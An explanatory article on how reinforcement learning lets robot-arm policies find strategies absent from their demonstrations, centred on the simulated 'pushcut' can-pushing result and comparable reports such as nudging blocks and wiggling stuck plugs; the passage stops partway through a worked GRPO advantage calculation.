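# New strategies that robot policies find through reinforcement learning, beyond their demonstrations

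## What do demonstrations teach a robot policy, and what does reinforcement learning add?

A robot policy is the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. For robot arms that handle objects, the policy is now usually a neural network, which engineers often train in two stages. The network first learns to copy demonstrations, which are recordings of a human operator or a scripted planner completing the task. It then practices by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the robot attempts the task repeatedly, each attempt (a rollout) gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Several teams have reported that policies trained this way do things that none of their demonstrations showed. For example, *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that pushes a can to its target, although every demonstration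 showed the can being picked up.

### From camera image to movement

Most of the policies discussed here are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes in camera images and a written instruction, sometimes along with the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements for the arm and gripper. Developers start with a model that already handles images and text and train it further to produce robot actions.

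Much of the later RL work builds on OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model with public code and weights. Given one image and one instruction, it predicts seven numbers for the next small movement: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. The underlying language model outputs tokens (the word fragments of its vocabulary) and can't output numbers directly, so *OpenVLA* (2024) divides the range of each number into 256 equal bins and gives each bin a token, overwriting the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary. The range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, so that a few extreme movements don't widen the bins. If a robot's sideways steps mostly stayed within two centimeters either way, one bin would be about 0.16 millimeters wide. There is no token for "grasp" or "push", so the model produces each as a long sequence of these small movements.

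The network gives every bin a probability, and a program can draw from those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely bin. The same policy can then make different attempts from the same starting position, which trial and error requires. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, got better imitation by having the network predict the seven numbers directly, but that version gives one fixed output for each input, so Li and colleagues went back to tokens for their RL experiments.

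Many VLAs also output an action chunk, a sequence of several movements that the robot completes before the network receives a new image. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, borrowed the idea from psychology, where a chunk is a group of actions that a person executes as one unit. Li and colleagues used chunks of 8 movements in one set of tasks and 25 in another. The can task takes about 150 movements, so with chunks of 25 the policy makes six or seven decisions in the whole task.

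### Training stages, and two sets of demonstrations

Training typically runs in three stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a large, mixed collection of robot recordings. OpenVLA, for example, was pretrained on 970,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than 70 data sets covering many robots, scenes and tasks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the network then learns to reproduce the actions in a much smaller set of demonstrations of the target task on the target robot. The last stage is RL fine-tuning, and the policy it starts from is called the base policy.

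Two benchmarks supply most of the tasks. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has 130 simulated tasks with written instructions, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the arm. *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Its demonstrations come from programs that a language model writes and then corrects based on failed runs. Li and colleagues used 500 demonstrations for each group of ten LIBERO tasks and 1,000 for each RoboTwin 2.0 task. They suspect that such sets are rather uniform, and that policies therefore learn a narrow range of solutions.

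Li and colleagues tested whether RL works without the middle stage, SFT, on five RoboTwin 2.0 tasks. The pretrained model never succeeded, so RL had no success to reinforce and the score stayed at zero. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, also skipped SFT, but on a simpler pick-and-place task. RL eventually reached about the same level as it did after SFT on only 140 demonstrations, though it needed roughly twice as much practice. The two results need not conflict, because the pretrained model in the second study started with a low but presumably nonzero success rate, and the reward also credited completing stages of the task.

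"The demonstrations" can therefore mean either the pretraining recordings or the SFT set for the task. A movement that appears in none of 1,000 demonstrations of one task could still appear somewhere in 970,000 recordings of other tasks. When Li and colleagues write that all demonstrations of the can task grasp the can, they mean the SFT set. In their abstract, they describe patterns beyond those seen in the "previous training process", which would include the pretraining recordings too, and this broader claim is much harder to check.

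### Resemblance and results

Liu, Gao and colleagues set out the two training objectives in one notation. For a token-based VLA, and slightly simplified, imitation minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(o_t,\,a_t,\,l)\,\in\,D} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, l)$$

while reinforcement learning maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

θ denotes the network's weights, and π_θ(a_t | o_t, l) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a_t after observation o_t and instruction l. The first sum runs over the demonstrations D and shrinks as the policy assigns more probability to the demonstrator's action at each step. The second formula averages the score R(τ) over the policy's own rollouts τ. If R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, J is the policy's success rate.

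In the can example, the instruction is to place the can to the left of a pot, and every demonstration closes the gripper around the can, lifts it, carries it over and sets it down. Shifting probability toward pushing at the moment of the grasp increases the imitation loss, wherever the can would have ended up. Closing the gripper a few millimeters short of the can increases the loss very little, even though the grasp will fail. Under a success-or-failure reward, a push that moves the can to the left of the pot gets 1, while the failed grasp gets 0. J does not include the demonstrations, so they influence the outcome only through the base policy, which determines what the first rollouts look like.

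In practice the two computations are close relatives. A common way to increase J is to raise or lower the log-probability of each action the policy took, weighted by an "advantage", a number that is positive when things went better than expected afterwards and negative when they went worse. Imitation looks the same with every weight set to one and somebody else's actions in place of the policy's own. (RL algorithms such as GRPO, the one in *SimpleVLA-RL*, differ largely in how they compute the weight.)

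### Errors that compound

The main motive for adding RL was that an imitation policy's mistakes compound. Demonstrations show what to do in the situations a competent demonstrator gets into. A learned policy makes small mistakes that put the robot in slightly unfamiliar situations, where it makes more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. A policy that errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε expected mistakes over T steps of its own. With one error per thousand steps and a task of 150 steps, that is up to 22.5 expected mistakes, compared with 0.15 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes.

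That is a worst case, and later theory found that the error can grow more slowly or much faster, depending on the setting. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with the logarithmic loss, used in the formula above, the damage need not grow with the length of the task, provided that the network can represent the expert, the set of candidate policies is not too rich, and the total reward has a fixed ceiling. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for continuous movements, the error can grow exponentially with task length if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic, even in physical systems that damp out disturbances by themselves. Policies that output chunks fall outside that theorem and did better in the paper's simulations. A token-based VLA has discrete outputs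 but moves a real or simulated arm through continuous space, and neither paper settles which result fits it better.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger, in which the learner runs its own policy, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct action, and the learner trains on those labels. The policy now gets practice in situations that its own mistakes lead to, but the expert still defines what is right. RL also trains the policy on situations it reaches itself, and it no longer uses the expert as the standard. Training on those situations is enough to explain better recovery from errors, but finding a strategy that no expert would have shown also requires dropping the expert as the standard.

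A higher success rate after RL is not evidence that a policy has found a new strategy. Li and colleagues report that RL raised average success from 91.0% to 99.1% on LIBERO and from 38.3% to 68.8% on twelve RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, but a policy could make such gains just by grasping more reliably. Liu, Gao and colleagues compared RL with supervised fine-tuning under unfamiliar conditions and found that RL's advantage was largest in execution, for instance when the object started in a new position or moved partway through the task. RL had a moderate advantage with new objects and wordings, and none with changed backgrounds and textures. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if much of the benefit comes from learning to recover.

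### What earns the reward

The argument about pushing and grasping assumed an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the robot completed the task. LIBERO's success check works this way: the simulator tests conditions such as "A is on B" or "the drawer is open" and ends the episode when all of them hold, regardless of how the robot achieved them. Outcome rewards are simple to define but sparse. A rollout that fails at the last moment gets the same reward as one that never touched the object.

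Process rewards give the policy credit for intermediate steps, such as moving the gripper closer to the target or holding the object firmly. A bonus for a firm hold would favor grasping over pushing, which would put the designer's idea of the proper method back into the objective. Other process rewards are less prescriptive. In *WoVR* (2026), a vision-language model grades progress from 0 to 10 based on four consecutive frames. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) rewards situations and actions that are likely to occur in successful rollouts from the policy, and proves that the best policy under this reward is also best under the original outcome reward. The proof covers only that best policy. During training, such a reward presumably still favors whichever route produced the early successes.

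Some rewards depend on both success and speed. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) at the company Physical Intelligence subtract one point for every time step and give a large penalty for failure, so a quick success scores higher than a slow one. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, quick and slow successes score the same, as long as both finish before the time limit.

### Practice in simulation and on real robots

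Most of the RL experiments use simulation, where many copies of a task can run in parallel, the scene resets automatically, and the program has the position of every object. Li and colleagues trained on 1,000 starting arrangements per RoboTwin 2.0 task, in 12 to 24 hours on eight graphics processors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) lists the obstacles to doing the same with physical robots: safety, the effort of resetting the scene, and the number of attempts RL needs. *WoVR* instead trains the policy inside a "world model", a network that predicts the camera images an action would produce.

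Amin and colleagues trained physical robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They pretrained the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and aimed to improve it beyond imitation, which is at best as good as its data. For T-shirt folding, they collected 300 attempts per round on four robots. People judged whether each attempt succeeded and reset the scene, and in some of the other tasks an operator also took over to correct mistakes. The policy therefore learned from both its own experience and new human demonstrations, which makes it harder to tell where any given behavior came from.

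Simulation avoids that mixture, but its physics and images differ from those of the real world, and *VLA-Precision* (2026) still lists this "sim-to-real gap" as a limit on how reliably skills transfer. Li and colleagues trained policies purely in simulation and then ran them on two physical arms. Across four tasks, the policies trained with SFT alone succeeded 17.5% of the time on average, and those also trained with RL succeeded 38.5%.

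## What happened in the "pushcut" experiment?

The can-pushing robot existed only in simulation. Li and colleagues first described it in a September 2025 preprint, and again in their 2026 ICLR conference paper. They call the behavior "pushcut", for a push-driven shortcut.

### Tasks and demonstrations

Li and colleagues report pushing in three RoboTwin 2.0 tasks. In "move can pot", the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In "place A2B left" and "place A2B right", it has to put one object (A) to the left or right of another (B).

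RoboTwin generates the demonstrations of each task with a program, so the starting positions, lighting and clutter can change between demonstrations but the method stays the same. Chen and colleagues gave a language model a short description of each task, with programming tips, and the model wrote the program. The description of the can task specifies the grasp and the lift. In the A2B tasks, the program has to grasp A and place it 13 centimeters to the left or right of B's position. A program that follows these descriptions picks the object up every time.

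The policy was a version of OpenVLA-OFT, Kim and colleagues' refinement of OpenVLA. Li and colleagues gave it one camera image, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. To save computation, they left out the wrist cameras that the original OpenVLA-OFT uses. A wrist camera shows the gripper and the object close up, so grasping may be less precise without one. This could give pushing an advantage over grasping, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

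They trained a separate policy for each task, first with SFT and then with RL and a success-or-failure reward.

The published evidence of pushing consists of two sets of pictures. One set shows the can task, where the policy grasps the can and carries it to the pot after SFT but pushes it there after RL. The other set shows the same change in "place A2B right". Li and colleagues mention "place A2B left" in the text but show no pictures of it.

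### Success before and after RL

RL raised the success rate in all three tasks. Li and colleagues also ran the training with 100 demonstrations per task instead of 1,000:

| Task | 100 demonstrations, before → after RL | 1,000 demonstrations, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Move can pot | 9.4% → 51.6% | 28.1% → 61.2% |
| Place A2B left | 7.8% → 25.0% | 37.5% → 45.3% |
| Place A2B right | 7.8% → 27.2% | 28.7% → 37.5% |

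With 1,000 demonstrations, RL improved the can task by 33.1 percentage points, close to the average of 30.5 for the twelve RoboTwin 2.0 tasks in the main results. "Place A2B left" improved by 7.8 points, the least of the twelve. Pushing therefore appeared both where RL helped a lot and where it helped little, and we can't tell from the gains how much of the improvement came from pushing. In the A2B tasks, the policy might even have replaced some successful grasps with successful pushes, which wouldn't change the score.

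The A2B gains could also be partly luck. Each policy faced 100 test scenarios. If those are independent, the standard error of the difference between two such success rates is about 7 points. The gains of 7.8 and 8.8 points are barely larger than that, whereas the can task's gain is about five times as large. Li and colleagues ran each evaluation three times, but the policy always took its most likely action, so the repeats probably add little new information.

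In all three tasks, RL improved performance more when the policy had started from only 100 demonstrations. A policy with less training in grasping might switch to pushing more readily, but this is a guess, because Li and colleagues don't say whether the 100-demonstration policies pushed at all.

### What the success check accepts

A push can earn the reward because RoboTwin defines the test of success separately from the demonstrated method. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes a scripted expert for each RoboTwin task and a separate function, `check_success`, that checks whether a policy's attempt succeeded. The instruction to grasp the can shapes the expert's program and therefore the demonstrations, but it affects the reward only if someone also writes it into the success check.

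An older version of RoboTwin has a check of this kind for a different task, in which one arm passes a block to the other. In the code for that task, D-Robotics' *block handover*, success depends on the block's position and on an open gripper. The program also opens both grippers before the task begins. If the can task has a similar check, a robot that slides the can with an open gripper meets the gripper condition from the start, while a robot that grasps the can still has to let go of it.

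Li and colleagues do not give the exact success conditions for the three pushcut tasks. They write that grasping and pushing earn equal rewards once the task is complete, so at least some pushes must count as success. If the check allows a wide margin for the can's final position, a rough shove would pass, while a narrow margin would require a controlled push that stops in the right place. If the can also has to end up standing, a push that knocks it over fails. How impressive the behavior is depends partly on these conditions, which can't be determined from the pictures alone.

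### The authors' interpretation

Li and colleagues argue that SFT "merely replicates patterns from demonstrations", while RL lets the policy discover new strategies. They consider the outcome reward crucial because it doesn't constrain how the policy does the task.

Their training algorithm, GRPO, does treat the two methods alike. It compares eight rollouts from the same starting arrangement and computes the advantage of each from their rewards R:

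$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose two grasps and one push succeed, and the other five rollouts fail. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each success has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77, so the push gets the same reinforcement as each successful grasp. If pushes succeed more often than grasps over many such groups, training will tend to shift probability toward pushing.

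This makes the paper's account of the reward plausible, but the paper doesn't test it directly. A direct test would be to train the same policy again with a bonus for holding the can and see whether the pushing disappears. The outcome reward permitted the push, but without that comparison we don't know whether a more prescriptive reward would have prevented it. A push that succeeds often enough could still earn more reward on average than an unreliable grasp with a small bonus.

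The paper's description of SFT is too strong. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, the can policy still failed in about 72% of its attempts, and in those attempts the arm didn't faithfully copy a successful demonstration. Some of the failures may have included accidental pushes. A policy can depart from its demonstrations just by imitating them badly, but only a reward or some other form of selection would favor the departures that happen to work.

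Li and colleagues also compare pushcut to the "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the company DeepSeek trained with RL to reason. While training an early version, DeepSeek's researchers saw it stop partway through a math problem and reconsider its approach, which they called an "aha moment". Li and colleagues see a parallel because both behaviors emerged through exploration during RL.

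The parallel is fair for the training, since both teams rewarded results and left the method open, but the behaviors are quite different. The language model changed its approach within a single answer, and a reader can follow the change in its text. The robot policy outputs only movements, and the pictures show a completed push, with no sign that the policy began a grasp, or represented one internally, and then abandoned it. The difference between the "before" and "after" pictures came from many updates to the network's weights, so the term "aha moment" suggests a sudden insight for which there is no evidence.

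### How often, how fast and where

Li and colleagues don't report how often the policy pushes, which is the largest gap in the evidence. With a success rate of 61.2% in the can task, the policy could have pushed in nearly every success or in only a few. The pictures show that the policy did push, and the paper's wording suggests that pushing was typical after RL, but readers can't check whether it was.

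The paper doesn't report how often the policy pushed before RL either. If it pushed in 5% of its attempts after SFT and in 80% after RL, then RL made an existing behavior common. If it never pushed in thousands of attempts before RL, there would be stronger evidence that RL discovered the behavior. The published pictures show the SFT policy grasping, but they fit either case because one picture sequence shows only one attempt.

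It's also unclear whether the pictured attempts come from training or evaluation, because Li and colleagues don't label them. During training, the program draws actions at random, so a push could be a rare draw. In evaluation it always takes the most likely action, so a push would mean that pushing had become the policy's default in that situation. They write that pushing emerged during RL training and describe it as something the model had learned by the end, which suggests that the pictured pushes weren't rare draws.

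They call the push "more efficient" but give no separate times or step counts for grasping and pushing. A push is probably shorter, since it skips closing the gripper, lifting, lowering and letting go. It could also fail less often, which is the only kind of efficiency that earns a higher reward here.

The reward ignores time, but speed may still have mattered indirectly. The training formula averages over the actions in each rollout, so each action in a short success has more weight in training than each action in a long one. Rollouts also had a time limit of 200, 400 or 800 steps, depending on the task. If the limit for the can task was 200, a robot that needed about 150 steps for a clean grasp-and-place had only about 50 left to recover from a fumble. A quicker method would then succeed more often.

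The experiments on physical arms used other tasks, so they don't fill these gaps. Li and colleagues report results for stacking bowls, placing a cup, picking up a bottle and pressing a bell, though their text lists a block handover instead of the cup. RL raised the success rate from 38% to 70% for the bowls and from 0% to 14% for the bottle, with 50 trials per task. They attribute the bottle gain to more precise movements, because the bottle falls over unless the arm lines up correctly on the first try. Better precision could also explain part of the gain on the can task, without any change of strategy.

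A push that works in simulation might fail on a real table because the friction may differ. If a gripper slowly pushes a can of radius r at height h on a table with friction coefficient μ, the can tips over when μh is greater than r, ignoring friction at the gripper. A drinks can with a radius of 3.3 centimeters can be pushed up to 11 centimeters above the table without tipping at μ = 0.3, but only up to 6.6 centimeters at μ = 0.5. A push at 8 centimeters would therefore slide the can across the first table and knock it over on the second. A grasp that lifts the can avoids this particular problem.

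No replication or later count of pushes has turned up. In January 2026, Li and colleagues announced new results from RL on real robots. They highlighted the policy's ability to recover from mistakes but reported no measurement of pushing. The closest outside result is in *RL with RoboTwin Benchmark*, a guide for RLinf, an open-source framework for training robot policies. RLinf's developers also trained OpenVLA-OFT on the can task with GRPO, and success rose from 9.37% to 83.59%. This confirms that RL can produce a large gain on the task, but they don't report whether the robot grasps the can or pushes it. RLinf can save videos of training and evaluation runs, so users could count the pushes by watching them.

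## What other new behaviors have been reported, in simulation and on real robots?

Pushcut happened only in simulation, but several other teams describe changed behavior after RL, some of it on physical robots. Their reports mix claims that the robot does what the demonstrations showed, only faster or more reliably, with claims that it does something else. One way to tell these apart is to look at the sequence of contacts, meaning what touches what, where, and in which order. Doubling the speed of a demonstrated grasp leaves this sequence the same, but pushcut changes it because the gripper never holds the can.

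None of these teams reports how often its policy uses the changed behavior. The evidence is mostly a few video frames and, in some cases, the researchers' statement that the demonstrations contain nothing similar.

### Nudging, wiggling and pushing

The most varied examples come from *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* by Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026). (This is Kinam Kim, not the Kim behind OpenVLA-OFT.) They used a single robot arm, a Franka Research 3, for five short tabletop tasks. As the base policy, they fine-tuned GR00T-N1.5, an open VLA from NVIDIA, on 30 demonstrations per task, which a person recorded by teleoperation (steering the robot remotely). They then froze the base policy and trained a residual policy, a small network that adds a correction to each of the base policy's actions.

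The team trained the residual policy only in simulation. Its inputs are the positions and orientations of the objects, the state of the arm and the base policy's proposed action, with no camera images. These inputs are nearly the same in simulation and in the lab, so the team could use the residual policy on the real robot without further training. Across 100 real trials, successes rose from 42 to 76.

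| Task | Successes in 20 real trials, before → after | Behavior reported as new |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 7 → 17 | Nudges the block into a graspable orientation first |
| Put a block in a bowl | 9 → 16 | Same nudge |
| Stack two cubes | 7 → 15 | Pushes toward the cube when the grasp is misaligned |
| Close a drawer | 14 → 20 | Keeps contact until the drawer is shut |
| Stand a cup up | 5 → 8 | None |

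The nudges are the clearest new contacts. The residual policy uses them to turn a badly oriented block, while a human operator would presumably turn the gripper. Orientation matters because the objects in the first two tasks, which Kim and colleagues call cubes, are blocks 12 and 8 centimeters long and 4 centimeters wide. A gripper can easily close across the width but may not open far enough for the length. The team reports no nudges in the stacking task, where the cubes measure 4 centimeters on every side.

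The other two behaviors are smaller changes. Closing a drawer already involves pushing it, but after reinforcement learning the gripper stays on the drawer until it is closed, whereas the base policy lifted off too early.

The reward may have directly reinforced some of this behavior, because it was a process reward with several stages. In the drawer task, the first stage measures how far the drawer has closed, so each further centimeter of pushing increased the reward. In the stacking task, the stages are reaching, grasping, aligning and stacking, and a push that brought the gripper closer to the cube plausibly increased the reward for reaching even before the grasp succeeded.

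For the block and bowl, the stages are reaching, grasping, carrying and placing, with none for turning the block. The nudge could still have earned a reward immediately. The stages use measures of distance, orientation or contact, but Kim and colleagues don't specify which stage uses which. If "reaching" includes the angle between gripper and block, turning the block earns a reward immediately. If it doesn't, the nudge earns a reward only through the grasp it makes possible, which would make it a more interesting discovery.

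Most of the improvement probably came from better aim. The base policy often hovered above the cube or stopped short of it, and the residual policy moved the gripper the rest of the way. With a stronger base policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the real robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts at the bowl task both with and without the residual policy. The new contacts may therefore compensate for a weak base policy, though the team doesn't say whether the nudge appeared with the stronger one.

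One person could watch all thirty recordings for each task, so it should be easy to check the claim that none of them contains a nudge. The robot also performed these behaviors with real friction and real objects.

In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence report another new way of making contact, which a robot found when a plug got stuck. The two-armed robot learned four precise tasks: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a charger, and plugging in an Ethernet cable. The researchers fine-tuned the base policy, π0.6, on 1 to 10 hours of teleoperated demonstrations per task. A small network then learned to edit the policy's actions, entirely through practice on the real robot. An operator gave a reward of 1 when the robot succeeded.

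Before RL, the robot probed for the Ethernet port by approaching, backing off slightly, readjusting and trying again, sometimes several times. After RL, it approached and inserted the plug in one fluid motion. If the first attempt failed, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector, using the slight give in the parts. Xu and colleagues state that this behavior does not occur in the demonstrations.

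People often wiggle stuck plugs to free them, so this behavior is new only in the sense that it is missing from the data set. An operator steering the robot remotely may not feel the plug catch, which could explain why nobody demonstrated it.

The team attributes the wiggle purely to the robot's own exploration, but operators could take over during training, and their movements then entered the training data. If an operator wiggled a stuck plug, the policy could have learned it from that. This is less likely because the team also fine-tuned the base policy by imitation on the same human corrections, and that version succeeded about as often as the RL policy but gained much less speed. Checking whether the imitation version or the operators ever wiggled the plug would give more direct evidence.

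In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues gave their robots an artificial banana, an object that wasn't in the demonstrations. They finished the work at Google DeepMind in April 2024, so it predates pushcut. The demonstrations showed people using a robot arm to push blocks around a table. After some RL practice with the blocks, the team replaced them with the banana and asked the robots to push it to various places on the table. In about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from about 63% to 85%.

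A badly placed push spins a banana instead of moving it. After practice, the robots pushed at the middle or at the tips, which keeps the banana from turning. They were still pushing an object across a table, and only the point of contact was new, which is a smaller change than replacing a grasp with a push. Ghasemipour and colleagues write of skills that go far beyond the demonstrated behavior, which seems too strong for this example. But it is unusually easy to argue that the behavior was new relative to the robot demonstrations, because none of them included a banana.

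The reward in this experiment came from the model itself. During imitation, the model also learned to predict how many steps remain until the goal. During practice, a frozen copy of it supplied the reward

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g)$$

where d is the predicted number of remaining steps, o_t the camera image and other input at time t, and g the goal. If the prediction falls from 40 steps to 37, the robot earns 3. A push that spins the banana without bringing it closer should earn little, wherever the arm touched it. The reward therefore left the point of contact open. It did still depend on the demonstrations, because it measured progress by how long the demonstrators would have needed to finish.

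### Grasping again after a failure

Regrasping is harder to classify than a nudge or a wiggle because the robot repeats a movement it has seen many times, but in a situation that may never have come up in the demonstrations.

Liu and colleagues provide the best measurements, from a simulated WidowX arm that has to put an object on a plate. Their demonstrations came from a motion planner, a program that computes an efficient path for the arm. They trained imitation policies on up to 64,000 demonstrations, found that performance leveled off at about 16,000, and used the policy trained on that many as the baseline. Their RL policy started from 140 demonstrations and was then trained by trial and error, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it.

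The RL policy did 42.6% better than the baseline in a test with unseen objects and tables. Liu and colleagues describe the two as comparable under training conditions, but their detailed results show a clear gap there as well:

| Test | Grasped the object, imitation / RL | Completed the task, imitation / RL |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 92.2% / 97.4% | 78.1% / 93.8% |
| New objects | 81.8% / 87.5% | 45.3% / 71.4% |
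| New object and plate positions | 86.5% / 94.3% | 56.8% / 80.7% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 64.6% / 91.7% | 33.9% / 79.7% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 57.3% / 89.1% | 28.6% / 74.5% |

With new objects, RL added about 6 points to the grasp rate but 26 points to the success rate, so most of the gain came after the grasp. This fits an example rollout in which the imitation policy kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. When the object moved during the attempt, RL raised the grasp rate by 32 points. The simulator moved the object at the fifth step, and the demonstrations average about 20 steps. This test therefore probably measures how well the arm changes direction on the way to the object more than how well it recovers from a missed grasp.

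The example rollouts provide separate evidence of recovery. After a failed grasp, the RL policy tried again, while the imitation policy continued with the task. Liu and colleagues think the imitation policy did not retry because the planner's demonstrations contain no failed grasps. If so, the full sequence of a failed grasp followed by a second attempt is not in the demonstrations.

The individual movement is much less novel. The policy receives only the current camera image, so it has no record of the missed grasp. It reaches for an object lying on the table, as it does at the start of every attempt, but with the gripper already close by. RL extended a demonstrated skill to situations that never arose for the planner. This is useful, and is much of what people mean when they call a robot robust, but the robot hasn't found another way to do the task.

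Liu and colleagues also show that the RL trajectories cover more of the workspace, and more gripper orientations, than the imitation trajectories, which stay close to the planner's paths. However, they plotted trajectories from training, when the RL policy drew its actions at random and presumably made many poor attempts. The plot therefore shows that the policy had more varied experience, but not whether the finished policy takes more varied routes when it succeeds.

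The pushcut experiment had no bonus like the 0.1 given here for holding the object. But this study can't show whether such a bonus prevents pushing, because the object had to end up on top of a plate, which makes pushing difficult anyway.

The most impressive regrasping on a physical robot is probably in shoe lacing. In *GR-RL*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed robot at ByteDance to thread a shoelace through an eyelet. The robot received a reward of 1 only when the lace had gone through the correct eyelet and was back on the table. Imitating all the demonstrations gave a success rate of 45.7%. This rose to 61.6% when the team removed segments in which the operator moved further from finishing the task, and to 72.7% when they added mirror images of the data. Practice on the robot added only the last 10.6 points, for a final rate of 83.3%.

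The finished policy tries again when it drops the lace or misses the eyelet. If it holds the lace too far from the tip, it drops the lace on the shoe and picks it up closer to the tip. It straightens a crooked shoe before threading, pulls a distant shoe nearer, and pulls out the correct end of the lace when the other end lies on top.

The ByteDance team does not claim that the robot came up with these behaviors during practice, and the data gives reason to doubt that it did. The teleoperators made mistakes and tried again, and the team marked those retries in the recordings. The published pictures show only the finished policy, so the robot may have done all of this before it practiced. *GR-RL* is good evidence that a robot can choose a temporary setback when it helps later, but weak evidence that the maneuver came from RL.

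The team's value function, a network that estimates how close an attempt is to success, suggests why training would preserve such a setback. Its estimate jumps when the robot puts the lace down to improve its grip. The output of a simpler network, trained to predict how much of the attempt had passed, hardly changes. *GR-RL* used the value function to decide which parts of the demonstrations to keep, so a policy could learn from human examples alone to let go of the lace.

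### Faster execution

The Ethernet task has the most detailed figures on speed. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a company post about the same work, gives a median of 66 timesteps for the insertion after RL (about 1.3 seconds at the robot's 50 steps per second). The teleoperated demonstrations took 146 timesteps (about 2.9 seconds) and the base policy took 228 (about 4.6 seconds). Half of the RL trials were faster than every demonstration. Training took two hours, including 15 minutes of robot data.

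The base policy was slower than the operators it had copied, probably because of its probing. If RL had only removed the probing, the robot might have taken about as long as the operators, who needed 146 steps. To finish in 66, it also had to move faster than they did or avoid pauses and corrections that they needed. It could do all of this without a new sequence of contacts. The wiggle helps only when the first attempt fails, so we can't tell how much of the speed comes from it without knowing how often that happened.

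The training method discounts later rewards, so a reward of 1 for success favors faster policies, though not any particular way of being fast. A success after T steps is worth γ^T, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99 per step, for example, a success would be worth 0.52 after 66 steps, 0.23 after 146 and 0.10 after 228. A policy that backs away from the port and tries again loses value with every extra step, even if it always succeeds in the end.

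*RL Token* also compares other training methods on this task. DSRL, which uses RL only to choose among actions the base policy can already generate, reached a high success rate but gained much less speed. HIL-SERL, an earlier method that trains a small policy on a real robot with human corrections, did not learn the task. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the higher control rate (50 steps per second instead of the original 10) and to the lack of limits on where the arm could move. We can therefore infer little from this failure about how HIL-SERL policies behave in the setting they were designed for.

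In the other tasks, RL improved reliability as well as speed. On the hardest part of the screw task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. Xu and colleagues don't describe a new technique for the screw, and better alignment would be enough to explain the gain. The screwdriver's tip is 10 centimeters from where the robot grips it, so even a small rotation of the gripper moves the tip noticeably.

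Amin and colleagues also reported gains in speed and reliability. When they added data from practice and human corrections, successful completions per hour more than doubled for espresso making and for folding varied laundry, and the failure rate fell by about half. For T-shirts, two rounds of practice without human corrections raised successful folds per hour by 50%. The first round brought the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster.

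Amin and colleagues' closest example of a changed method is a stricter shirt-folding test, in which the collar had to end up centered and facing up. They laid out the shirts in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold them wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. It had learned to avoid a particular mistake, but they don't describe any movement missing from the demonstrations. They call their exploration method naive because it relies on randomness in the policy and on human interventions to find new solutions.

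In a November 2025 post about that work, Amin and colleagues expected demonstrations to "define new behaviors" and the robot's own experience to perfect them. Their results fit that expectation. Four months later, the same company reported the plug-wiggling behavior, which it said no demonstration had defined.

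## How does training find a behavior that no demonstration shows?

The training algorithm relies on random variation and a score, without a list of strategies to try. It can find a new strategy, such as a push, if the behavior happens by accident, works, and then recurs often enough for training to build on it.

### From accident to habit

During training, Li and colleagues' policy samples its action tokens randomly, so the arm moves slightly differently in each of the eight rollouts in a group. A deviation of a few millimeters in one action chunk can put the gripper beside the can instead of around it, which changes the rest of the rollout.

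Random draws alone are unlikely to produce a complete, clean push, so the behavior seems more likely to have started with a botched grasp. The gripper might come down next to the can and make a few sideways movements toward the pot too early, before the arm has lifted. It would then shove the can along, and if the can stopped in the right place, the rollout would score 1. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues don't show the first successful push from training, but it requires only a couple of errors in an otherwise demonstrated sequence.

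The next step is reinforcement, and GRPO (short for Group Relative Policy Optimization) gives the most of it to rare successes. If one of eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx +2.65, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{0 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx -0.38$$

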